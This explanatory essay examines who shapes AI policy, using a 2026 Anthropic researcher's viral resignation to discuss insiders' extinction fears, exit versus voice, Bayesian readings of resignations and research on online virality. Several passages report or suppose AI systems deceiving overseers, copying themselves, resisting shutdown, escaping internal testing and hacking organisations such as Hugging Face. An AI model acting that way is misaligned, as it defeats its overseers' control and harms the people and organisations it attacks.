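# Who shapes AI policy: public pressure, researchers and the effects of resignation letters

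## The claim that the public, not researchers, decides

AI policy consists of the laws, government decisions and company rules on how people build, test, sell and use artificial intelligence. For years it was mostly a subject for specialists, but by the autumn of 2026 it had a mass audience. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and posted his reasons on the social network X, accusing Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) put the post's views at more than 100 million within days.

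Some observers see episodes like this as a sign that the public now shapes AI policy more than researchers do. Some also expect posts like Coxon's to make it harder for the leading companies to hire and keep staff. Each claim depends on several steps, any of which could fail even if the others hold.

### The companies, and what their own staff fear

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. According to *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), they aim to build superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. They hope to get there by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster.

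People who fear that AI could kill everyone argue that a superintelligent system might have drives that differ from what its overseers want, and nobody yet has a proven way to rule that out. If it can also plan better than its overseers, it could deceive them, copy itself elsewhere and resist shutdown. Self-improvement might produce such a system faster than people could understand or contain it. Benton says competition makes all of this worse, because a company that slows down to work on safety falls behind. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists a separate danger, that people could use powerful AI to design biological weapons or cripple critical infrastructure. Events in 2026 made the worry about control less abstract. Benton points to an attack in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

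Insiders estimate the danger as p(doom), the probability of doom, and Axios collected several of their views. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team (alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, gave no percentage, but expects humans to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without better alignment, in which case "most people could die". None of these figures comes from measured frequencies, as an insurer's figures for car accidents do. Axios explains that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented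 technology, while outsiders interpret it as they would the same figure from an aircraft manufacturer.

Other researchers think the whole exercise is unsound. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, considers complete extinction too improbable to be worth discussing, though he thinks AI-caused disasters such as attacks on infrastructure are worth debating. He expects self-improvement to run into human bottlenecks and the things AI is still bad at. He also suspects that life inside the labs, where he says people work with "a religious energy", distorts their forecasts.

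Lab culture alone cannot account for the concern. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 poll of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". However, the question combined extinction with an outcome that people might survive, so the answer is hard to compare with Hubinger's.

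Benton says that many of his former colleagues are terrified of the systems they work on but keep building them because they feel caught in a race. They believe less conscientious people would take their place if they stopped, though by continuing they may take part in enormous harm.

### Who makes AI policy

No single body makes AI policy, and "the public decides" could be true of one body and false of another.

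Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* describes the US Congress as deadlocked and the states as where lobbying now happens. California and New York require AI developers to meet transparency and reporting rules, and Illinois's approach adds mandatory third-party audits. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, wants to set national policy one state at a time, a plan he calls "reverse federalism." Congress could still override state laws with a federal one, which is known as preemption, and in June 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn was negotiating with the White House over a package that included some form of it.

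The executive branch can move much faster. That same month the Trump administration made Anthropic withdraw its Fable model. A week later the reason was still unclear. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* listed national security, disdain for the company, or both as possible reasons.

Regulators and courts matter even where no AI statute exists, because they apply older laws. Benton gives the example of companies agreeing to slow down together, which would currently risk antitrust liability because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. An antitrust agency or a judge could therefore determine whether a joint slowdown is possible.

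Local governments and voters control the land and power for data centres, which house the computers AI runs on. In some places residents vote on data centres directly in ballot measures. Lichtenberg cites a count by the tracking project Data Center Watch, which found that local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. The public does decide where companies may build, but these decisions have little bearing on how companies test a model before release.

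The labs' own rules largely govern those tests, including what a company will check and what result would stop a launch. Outsiders see little of this. Benton warns that a lab could lose control of its systems without the public knowing, which is one reason he wants independent assessment.

### A strong version and a weak version

The strong version of the claim is that public pressure decides AI policy and expert argument hardly matters. Lehane came close to it in Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026), saying that politicians all claim to lead but typically "follow where the voters are". The history of warnings about AI seems at first to support him. Lichtenberg observes that more senior and more credentialed people had said much the same as Coxon at least four times since 2023 without drawing a comparable response. If the argument stayed the same, it cannot explain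 why the response to Coxon was different.

That is correct, but it does not show that the public, not researchers, decides. A factor present on every occasion cannot explain why one turned out differently, but it may still have been necessary each time. Lambert compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which had dried out by September 2026 as AI grew more capable and the stakes rose, but even on dry ground a fire needs a match to start it.

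In the weak version of the claim, experts supply the message, but only public attention makes officials and companies act on it. Benton's position is close to this. He is optimistic that engineers can build the technical tools for managing the pace of AI progress, but he thinks political will is missing, as is legal protection for companies that agree to hold back. He wants the public to demand more disclosure from the labs, stricter reporting of accidents and near-misses, and independent checks.

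The weak version of the claim depends on salience, which is how much attention people give an issue, as distinct from which side they take. A voter may have favoured strict rules on AI for years without once thinking about them at an election. An official can ignore that voter at little risk. If the issue becomes salient, an official who ignores it starts to lose votes, even though the voter's opinion has not changed.

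Even here "only" may be too strong. On 10 August 2026 Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about cybersecurity incidents the company had disclosed in July. A second letter, which Rep. Casar's office (2026) published on 2 September, called Anthropic's reply "insufficient". Letters fall far short of legislation, but both predate Coxon's post, so at least one official had begun to press the company without a viral resignation to prompt him.

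Both versions are about who does shape AI policy, not who should. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says that governments, researchers, workers, civil society, independent experts and the public should all help shape it.

### The argument in six premises

A public resignation means leaving a job and publishing the reasons, in a post, letter, article or interview. The argument that such resignations move AI policy has six premises, counting the claim about hiring.

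1. A public resignation carries believable information. The person leaving has seen things that outsiders have not, and may give something up by going; Coxon told Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he left two months before his shares would have become his.
2. Some resignations spread widely and change what people think about.
3. Officials respond, with laws, orders or investigations that they would not otherwise have pursued.
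4. Applicants stay away. Labs depend on a talent pipeline, the route by which students and engineers become applicants and then employees, and public warnings put some people off entering it.
5. Colleagues who remain lose heart, or leave as well.
6. Labs need these people enough to change course in order to attract and keep them.

Premises 1 to 3 describe pressure that reaches the labs through government, and premises 4 to 6 describe pressure through the labour market. Either kind of pressure could work alone. Congress might pass a strict law while applications to Anthropic keep rising, or a lab might soften its plans to keep its engineers while Congress does nothing.

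Premise 1 matters less to whether a resignation has an effect than to whether that effect is good. A post can spread, and officials can react to it, even if it gives outsiders no reliable information.

Premise 6 poses a difficulty for the strong version of the claim. If labs change course because losing researchers would harm them too much, then researchers do have power over AI policy, and they may be able to use it without public pressure.

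### The case for staying

The rival view is that researchers have more influence inside a lab than they would after leaving, because few people have their skills. In a commentary published by Brookings, an unnamed technologist estimated that perhaps 100 people knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the commentary adds that the number has since grown. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes rival companies hiring from the same small pool. Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026) reports that competition for the most sought-after researchers has pushed pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. One OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people.

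Curi's main example is OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. Lovely (2026) drew on internal messages in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* and credits the staff. Employees also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, and the company went on to back a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. If the employees are right, researchers changed a lab's position, and that position then influenced legislators, without any viral post.

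They may be wrong, or only partly right. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's policy positions follow from what it sees in its own technology. Sources close to the companies said executives were adapting to a political backlash against AI, which would again be public pressure. The change in policy fits all three explanations. Dissent also has limits. Around the same time, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi reads as a signal of how much dissent the company will tolerate.

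Lab employees can speak out without leaving their jobs. In July 2026, a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" urged the US government to build international means of deliberately slowing AI development, for use if the technology starts to escape human control. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported over 1,200 signatures from staff at frontier labs, who signed without resigning.

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, has told staff who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. But in the same appeal, Bengio (2026) concedes that people inside have "vastly more information and resources" than the public to do some good with. Researchers can also try to influence policy without working at a lab or resigning from one, as Bengio did in September 2026 when he briefed the United Nations Security Council on recent AI incidents. He told its members that the companies had no convincing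 technical solutions to the risks they admit (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). The speech came two weeks after Coxon's post, so it is hard to tell how much of his audience's attention was due to his standing as a scientist and how much to existing alarm.

### The main departures

When well-known people leave Silicon Valley companies, their announcements are usually bland, but *Why are AI leaders fleeing?* (2026) likened the exits from AI companies that February to whistleblowers' warnings. These exits come up most often in the argument over public resignations.

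- May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google so that he can speak freely about the risks of AI.
- April 2024: Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, leaves OpenAI.
- May 2024: Jan Leike, co-leader of OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI, leaves the company.
- February 2026: Mrinank Sharma, head of Anthropic's safeguards research team, leaves the company.
- February 2026: Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, leaves OpenAI over what CNN (2026) called its "emerging advertising strategy".
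- September 2026: Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic after four months there, having earlier worked at OpenAI.
- October 2026: David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, leaves the company, as Digital Market Reports reported that month.

Others left in the same years, including Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, who left in May 2024, and Benton, who quit Anthropic less than two weeks before Coxon did.

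## What a public resignation tells outsiders

Outsiders cannot inspect a frontier lab, so they judge it partly by what its staff do. A public resignation shows them that an insider thought things were bad enough to leave, but it is less obvious how much more they should conclude from it.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of how people respond when an organisation gets worse. Hirschman distinguished exit, which is leaving, from voice, which is staying and objecting. A shopper exits by changing brands, and a citizen uses voice by signing a petition. When people leave, managers learn that something is wrong but not what it is. People who stay and object can explain the problem, but managers can more easily ignore a critic who has nowhere else to go.

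Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice. Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. He thought this was because the customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, which left the railways without the people most likely to complain.

A public resignation combines what Hirschman called exit (leaving) and voice (protesting). He thought the combination made sense where an organisation's output affects everyone. Someone who dislikes a brand of soap can stop using it, but an official who quits a government over a war still has to live with the war, and so has reason to keep fighting the policy from outside. Coxon is in the same position, since quitting Anthropic would not protect him from the extinction he fears.

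Jacob Coxon gave up his voice inside Anthropic when he resigned. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) argues that he might have done more good by pressing his concerns there, unless Anthropic was ignoring him completely.

Other ways of objecting give outsiders different information. A silent departure is exit without voice. When Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI, he praised the company publicly, and outsiders could only guess at his reasons. A leaker passes documents to a journalist, often anonymously and while still in the job, so readers get something to check but may know nothing about the leaker's motives. Whistleblowing in the legal sense means reporting suspected wrongdoing through a legally protected channel, usually to a regulator, and the public may never hear of it. Current employees who sign an open letter, such as "Pacing the Frontier",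 use voice without exit. They can show that a concern is widespread, but a letter that hundreds of people will sign rarely contains much detail about any one company.

### How far one resignation should move a belief

Suppose, hypothetically, that an outsider thinks a lab has a 20% chance of being reckless and an 80% chance of being careful, and that a public resignation is twice as likely at a reckless lab, at 10% a year against 5%. Among 100 such labs, two of the 20 reckless ones and four of the 80 careful ones would have a public resignation this year. Two of those six labs are reckless, so hearing of a resignation should raise the outsider's estimate from 20% to 33%, which still leaves the lab more likely careful than reckless. By Bayes' rule, the new estimate depends on the starting estimate and the two-to-one ratio, not on the 10% and 5% themselves.

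For a big company, a ratio of two to one may be far too high. In a second invented case, a lab has 5,000 employees, each with a 0.1% chance of resigning publicly in a given year whatever the lab does. The chance that none of them does is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7%, so the chance that at least one does is about 99%. An outsider therefore learns almost nothing about the lab from the bare fact that someone resigned publicly. Even if recklessness doubled each employee's chance, at least one resignation would go from very likely to almost certain, and the outsider's estimate would rise only from 20% to 20.1%.

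The number of resignations would be more informative. If recklessness doubles the resignation rate, a careful lab would have about five a year and a reckless one about ten, and an outsider who counted ten should raise the probability that the lab is reckless from 20% to roughly 63%. That calculation assumes employees decide independently, which is wrong if one resignation prompts the next.

The 0.1% is probably too high for real labs, because so few people have left them with a public warning since 2023. If each employee's chance of resigning this way were 0.01% at a careful lab and 0.02% at a reckless one, a single resignation would raise the estimated chance that the lab is reckless from 20% to 29%. Nobody knows the true rates, so outsiders have to rely mostly on the details of each case.

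### What Coxon alleged, and what he had seen

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced all seven of his posts. Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He said many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes but felt they must get to superintelligence first because they trusted nobody else to behave well. He called this a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He also said executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and admit to fear in private. He was hopeful about agreements between American labs, but thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving AI models.

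None of this is an accusation of a specific wrong. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure they are under, but not fake. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His charge of irresponsibility is therefore a judgement about the race. A reader could accept every fact in the thread and still reject that judgement, for instance by agreeing with Anthropic that a less careful company would otherwise win.

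Coxon was a little more specific a week later, in a question-and-answer session on X. According to 凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Business Insider, he said Anthropic's leaders had largely set off the latest race towards recursive self-improvement because they believed it was inevitable. He added that OpenAI had dropped projects such as Sora, its video generator, to keep up. Coxon had worked at OpenAI and may have known this, but outsiders can do little to check why executives cancelled a product.

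Critics also object that he had only recently joined. He says he spent four months at Anthropic. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), cites a Daily Caller report that he joined only in July, mentions critics who put his stay at six weeks, and adds that he worked on pretraining, not alignment. A short stay on another team does weaken him as a witness to how Anthropic oversees its models, since he would have seen only part of that work. It matters much less for his claim that the people building AI are afraid of it, because he had spent three years among such people at two companies, and others could contradict him if he was wrong.

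### What leaving cost him

*Job Market Signaling* (Michael Spence, 1973) explains why employers might value a degree even if students learned nothing useful from it. A degree takes less effort for able people, so less able people won't find it worth the trouble, and employers can tell the two groups apart. The same reasoning, which economists call costly signalling, applies to warnings. Anyone can issue a warning, but if the speaker gives up something that only a sincere person would give up, listeners have reason to think the speaker means it.

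By resigning, Coxon gave up his unvested equity, the shares that Anthropic had promised him but that he would forfeit if he left early. He told Mills that employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left two months short. He has not said what the shares were worth, but it may have been a lot. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. The timing is the most persuasive evidence that Coxon wanted more than attention, because he could have waited two months, published the same seven posts and kept the shares. If he really joined in July, he was further from owning any shares, but he still left without them. Mills contrasts him with researchers who resigned over safety after years of work,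 presumably with their shares already secured.

Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, which matters because another common objection is that the warnings are marketing. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports critics who say the labs exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favours established companies. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* relays Coxon's reply that he gains nothing if his words inflate Anthropic's value. If the critics are right that hype raises valuations, his words might also inflate OpenAI's. But he accused OpenAI of irresponsibility and suggested a ban on improving models, which would probably hurt its share price. The OpenAI shares could give him a motive in either direction, so they are weaker evidence about his sincerity than the Anthropic shares he gave up.

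Coxon denied in the thread that the fear was a "marketing stunt". Axios adds that its reporters had talked for months with dozens of people inside the labs, who sounded more and more frightened. Those people could all be exaggerating, but quitting and calling the company irresponsible shortly before it sells shares to the public would be an odd way for an employee to market it. The marketing theory explains executives' speeches better than it explains Coxon's resignation.

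Attention can also reward people who resign publicly, and it has to be weighed against what they gave up. Forlini (2026) notes in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon started a media tour the day he posted. paddo reports that the Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive with him 18 minutes before the thread went up, and that three accounts on AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo takes this for an ordinary press embargo, which seems right. The timing shows that Coxon planned his exit, as anyone who wanted to publicize a message would.

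Even a very large sacrifice would only show that he believes what he wrote, because people have given up far more than company shares for beliefs that turned out to be false.

### The colleagues who agreed

According to paddo, when earlier researchers resigned in protest, their colleagues mostly kept quiet. This time several answered within a day or two. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports that he later clarified that he considers today's models low risk and worries about future ones that repeatedly improve themselves.

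Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, posted in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". According to Nolan, he also said that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

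Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Lichtenberg describes Benton as an Anthropic safety researcher, but he had already quit by then, so Hubinger and Marks were the two who still worked there.

That difference matters because the people who resign are likely to be the most alarmed or fed up of the staff, and outsiders can expect them to sound that way even at a well-run lab. Hubinger and Marks, who had decided to stay, had jobs to protect and, presumably, shares that would lose value if the public came to distrust the company. Hubinger could also speak to whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence in a way that Coxon could not, because the question concerns his own department.

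In the invented example, one resignation raised the outsider's estimate from 20% to 33%. If a second person then spoke up for separate reasons, and the likelihood ratio was again two to one, the estimate would rise to 50%. If the second person had only absorbed the same office talk as the first, the estimate would stay at 33%.

There is some reason to suspect that people at the same AI company pick up their views from one another. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport guesses that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, and many of their employees, share a belief in technological salvation. Newport is a computer scientist with no formal ties to Silicon Valley, and he does not think that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. If he is right about the shared belief, three people at one company who agree about extinction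 may be closer to one independent opinion than to three. Influence among colleagues cannot explain all of the worry, however, because the researchers polled in 2024 were mostly academics, and many of them were worried too.

On 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Employees probably risk little by voicing a view their boss shares, so Hubinger's and Marks's posts are weaker evidence of conviction than they would be if agreeing were risky. The posts are still good evidence of what people at Anthropic think, and Amodei's remark adds to that evidence.

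Nobody still at the company endorsed Coxon's main charge, that Anthropic is acting irresponsibly. paddo notes that Amodei agreed about the problem but rejected the proposed solution. A day before the interview, Amodei had published an essay in favour of pacing AI development, which he said did not mean halting it. So the replies confirm that senior people are afraid and have no finished plan. More testimony cannot settle whether it is reckless to keep building under those conditions, because that is a question of judgement.

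### Kokotajlo and the contract

The most serious complaint about Coxon's thread is that it contained no new facts about how either company behaves. Forlini wanted emails, screenshots or specific times when leaders had ignored a warning. She quotes the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting" and feared that it would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News told her that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" because he revealed nothing private about the practices that worried him. Even Axios, which urged readers to take the warnings seriously, called them "impossible to validate or appraise".

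Forlini replies that a vague post may make it easier for others to speak, since they would not need proof. Coxon's claim about private fear was also arguably a factual one, and his colleagues promptly confirmed it. But outsiders learned nothing from the thread about whether Anthropic tests its models properly.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. That reason was no easier to check than Coxon's. But OpenAI had also asked him to sign an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause, a promise never to criticise the company. He refused, and later wrote on LessWrong that he expected the refusal to cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth, even though it had already vested. He stood to lose more than Coxon did, and gained only the freedom to speak about the company.

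In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement in Vox. It barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested shares. This explained some of the silence around earlier departures, and it meant outsiders had been wrong to take comfort from that silence, because people with complaints had a strong financial reason not to voice them.

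OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Piper then reported that company documents containing such powers bore his signature. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares. It also released them from the non-disparagement clause unless the promise had been mutual, and dropped the clause from its standard exit papers.

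OpenAI gave way quickly because reporters had copies of the contract, which left little to dispute, and the company could fix the problem by changing a document. The episode drew a far smaller audience than Coxon had, and it did nothing to address Kokotajlo's larger worry about how OpenAI would behave as AI approached human level.

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked them not to retaliate against staff who publish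 confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. A researcher who thinks a lab is being reckless within the law has no violation to report, which was Coxon's situation two years later.

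## Why some posts spread, and what they do to public opinion

Earlier public resignations from frontier labs reached much smaller audiences than Jacob Coxon's. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation post in February 2026 got about 1 million in its first 48 hours, according to Lichtenberg. Coxon's post had more than 115 million by the next day, according to Mills. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* put it at 142 million after about 36 hours. A day later, Newton (2026) gave 159 million in *The AI safety vibe shift*, 26 times Leike's total.

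### What a view count measures

X counts a view each time a post appears on a logged-in user's screen. People who scroll past without reading add to the count, and one person who sees the post five times can add five views. People who share a post to mock it also raise the total. X's software selects what most users see and tends to promote posts that are already getting replies, so a high count partly reflects this promotion.

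Lichtenberg overlooks this when he describes the views as "over 100 million accounts". Fewer people than that must have seen the post, and fewer still must have read all seven parts. Many of them were presumably outside the United States and cannot vote there.

Coxon's post did spread much further than Sharma's. These flaws don't explain the contrast, because they affect all three posts. Timing doesn't explain it either. Sharma's count covers 48 hours and Coxon's 142 million covers about 36, so the comparison slightly favours Sharma.

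### An audience that was already worried

By September 2026 many people had reasons of their own to be uneasy about AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that in July models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped internal testing and hacked companies, while people across the United States protested against data centres. Lichtenberg contrasts this with May 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton left Google and the tone of most AI coverage was astonishment, and with May 2024, when much of the public took the departures from OpenAI for a boardroom drama. He thinks Sharma resigned just as opinion on data centres was turning. Newton adds that AI felt less serious before Anthropic was worth $965 billion and its models had broken into at least three organisations.

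This helps to explain why September 2026 was a better time to publish a warning than 2024, but not why Coxon's warning did so much better than others from the same summer. Co-founders of Anthropic signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition in July, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Shortly before Coxon resigned, Pachocki also published an essay, "An Alien Mind", which warned about AI that improves itself in milder language than Coxon's. They had better credentials than Coxon and addressed the same worried public, but got a much smaller response.

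Sharma's post reached about a million views in February. That same month, Matt Shumer, who runs a small company that sells AI tools, published an essay on X called "Something Big Is Happening", which drew tens of millions. He compared the moment to February 2020, when few people had grasped what Covid was about to do, and warned that AI would soon upend office work. Shumer was not resigning and gave up nothing to write it. Since his essay spread so widely, Sharma's post can't have stalled mainly because people weren't ready for alarming posts about AI.

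What the two men wrote may matter more. Shumer wrote about his readers' jobs and told them how to prepare. Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" and, as Newton recalls, left to pursue a poetry degree. That gave readers little to act on or argue about.

### The message and the people who backed it

A stranger would have reacted quite differently to Leike's post than to Coxon's, although Lichtenberg calls the two nearly identical. Leike criticized OpenAI's priorities, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", whereas Coxon told readers that two companies were gambling with their lives.

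Some evidence suggests that the emotion a message provokes affects how far it spreads. In *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2012), Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman studied which of almost 7,000 *New York Times* articles readers emailed most. Articles that provoked awe, anger or anxiety were emailed more than average, and sad ones less. Berger and Milkman attributed this to arousal, arguing that anger and anxiety make people want to act, while sadness makes them withdraw. But positive articles were emailed more than negative ones overall, so frightening messages don't necessarily spread furthest. The findings also may not apply to reposting, since people often email articles to friends but repost them to strangers.

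Who gave the warning may have mattered too. Newton thinks the companies are poor messengers for warnings about AI because people can reasonably suspect their motives. That suspicion applies much more to Pachocki, who still works at OpenAI, than to someone who had just quit and attacked his employer.

Evan Hubinger's post agreeing with Coxon then drew another 41 million views. Hubinger had been giving similar warnings for years. Newton quotes a 2022 talk in which Hubinger guessed that an AI that thought it could kill us would do so. So the post contained little new, and it spread because of its timing and the thread it replied to. That makes its effect hard to measure. It gave journalists a better story and probably sent more people to Coxon's thread, but it would have drawn a much smaller audience if the thread had not already been spreading.

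Coxon had invited this kind of response by appealing to lab researchers to "consider what the next few years will actually feel like" (Fortune, 2026). Pachocki's essay and the July petition did not put the same pressure on colleagues to respond.

### A planned launch

On the day of Coxon's exclusive with the *Wall Street Journal*, Daniel Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast, one of the most popular in the world. In his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says all this looks like a very well-executed campaign. He suspects Coxon also told AI safety advocates of his plan that morning and asked them to amplify the post, which Lambert considers normal practice. But he doesn't believe anyone, including Coxon, knew how far it would go.

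Press coordination alone can't have been enough. Hinton explained his departure from Google in an interview with the *New York Times*, which also covered the "Right to Warn" letter on the day Kokotajlo and his colleagues published it in 2024. Both got a respectable amount of attention and then faded. A prominent newspaper story still probably makes a post more likely to spread, because it shows the post to many people at once, including other journalists.

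In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (2016), Sharad Goel and colleagues examined about a billion cases of people sharing links on Twitter, now called X. They found that the most popular items usually owed their reach to one or a few very large broadcasts, and that long chains of sharing between friends contributed less than the word "viral" suggests. A newspaper, a famous podcast or an account with millions of followers can make such a broadcast.

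The podcast is the weakest of these candidates. Rogan's episodes last for hours, and many listeners would have finished this one after Coxon's post had already spread widely. It may have helped more on the second and third days, by giving people who had just heard of the subject more to listen to.

Lambert's explanation combines several of these causes. He thinks public concern had been building all year because of the attack on Hugging Face and scientific breakthroughs such as OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. He attributes the rest of the post's spread to fear, which he calls "the simplest story". This is plausible, but he wrote it after the event, and someone could just as easily have written a similar explanation for Sharma's post if that had spread instead. Because only one post spread this widely and several causes were present at once,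 nobody can say how much each contributed.

### How much is luck

We can't rerun September 2026 to see how often Coxon's post would take off, but three sociologists ran a similar test with pop songs. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers assigned each of the others at random to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.

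Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, but where people could see the download counts, different songs became hits in different worlds, so popularity didn't depend only on the songs. The most popular songs also did better in these worlds, and the least popular did worse, than in the group who couldn't see the counts. Both effects grew when the researchers put the most popular songs at the top of the list. "Lockdown" by 52metro came first in one world and 40th in another. The group who couldn't see the counts, whose choices served as a measure of quality, ranked it 26th.

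Quality mattered somewhat. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but for songs in between almost any result was possible.

X resembles the sorted version of the experiment, since users can see how many people have viewed and liked a post, and the software shows popular posts to more people. A small early advantage, such as a few large accounts sharing Coxon's thread within minutes, could therefore have grown into an enormous one. Coxon's clear, frightening message probably made this possible, just as only some songs in the experiment were capable of winning. But the songs all started out equal, whereas Coxon had a newspaper exclusive and a more anxious public than Leike had. Those advantages could explain much of the gap without any luck.

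Later work suggests that much would still depend on luck even if analysts knew about all of them. *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (Travis Martin and colleagues, 2016) tried to predict how far Twitter posts would spread, using very detailed information about the content, the person posting and their past successes. The best models explained less than half of the variation. Newton, who writes about AI for a living, admits that Coxon's post made little impression on him at first.

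Coxon's result is a poor guide for anyone considering a public resignation as a way to influence policy. Leike and Sharma made the same kind of sacrifice but reached a much smaller audience, which is the more common outcome.

### Copying other people's beliefs

In a cascade, people adopt a belief or pass on a message because they see that others have. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) how sensible people can produce one.

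Suppose people decide one after another whether a warning is true, and it is equally likely to be true or false. Each person has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. They can see what earlier people decided, but not the clues those people had. The first person follows their own clue. If the second person's clue points the other way, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we assume they follow their own clue too.

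Now suppose the first two people both decide the warning is true, but the third has a clue that it is false. That clue cancels out one of the two in favour, and the one left gives a 70% chance that the warning is true. The third person should therefore ignore their own clue and agree. The fourth learns nothing from this, because the third would have agreed whatever their clue was. The fourth is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone who follows, so they all agree without adding any information.

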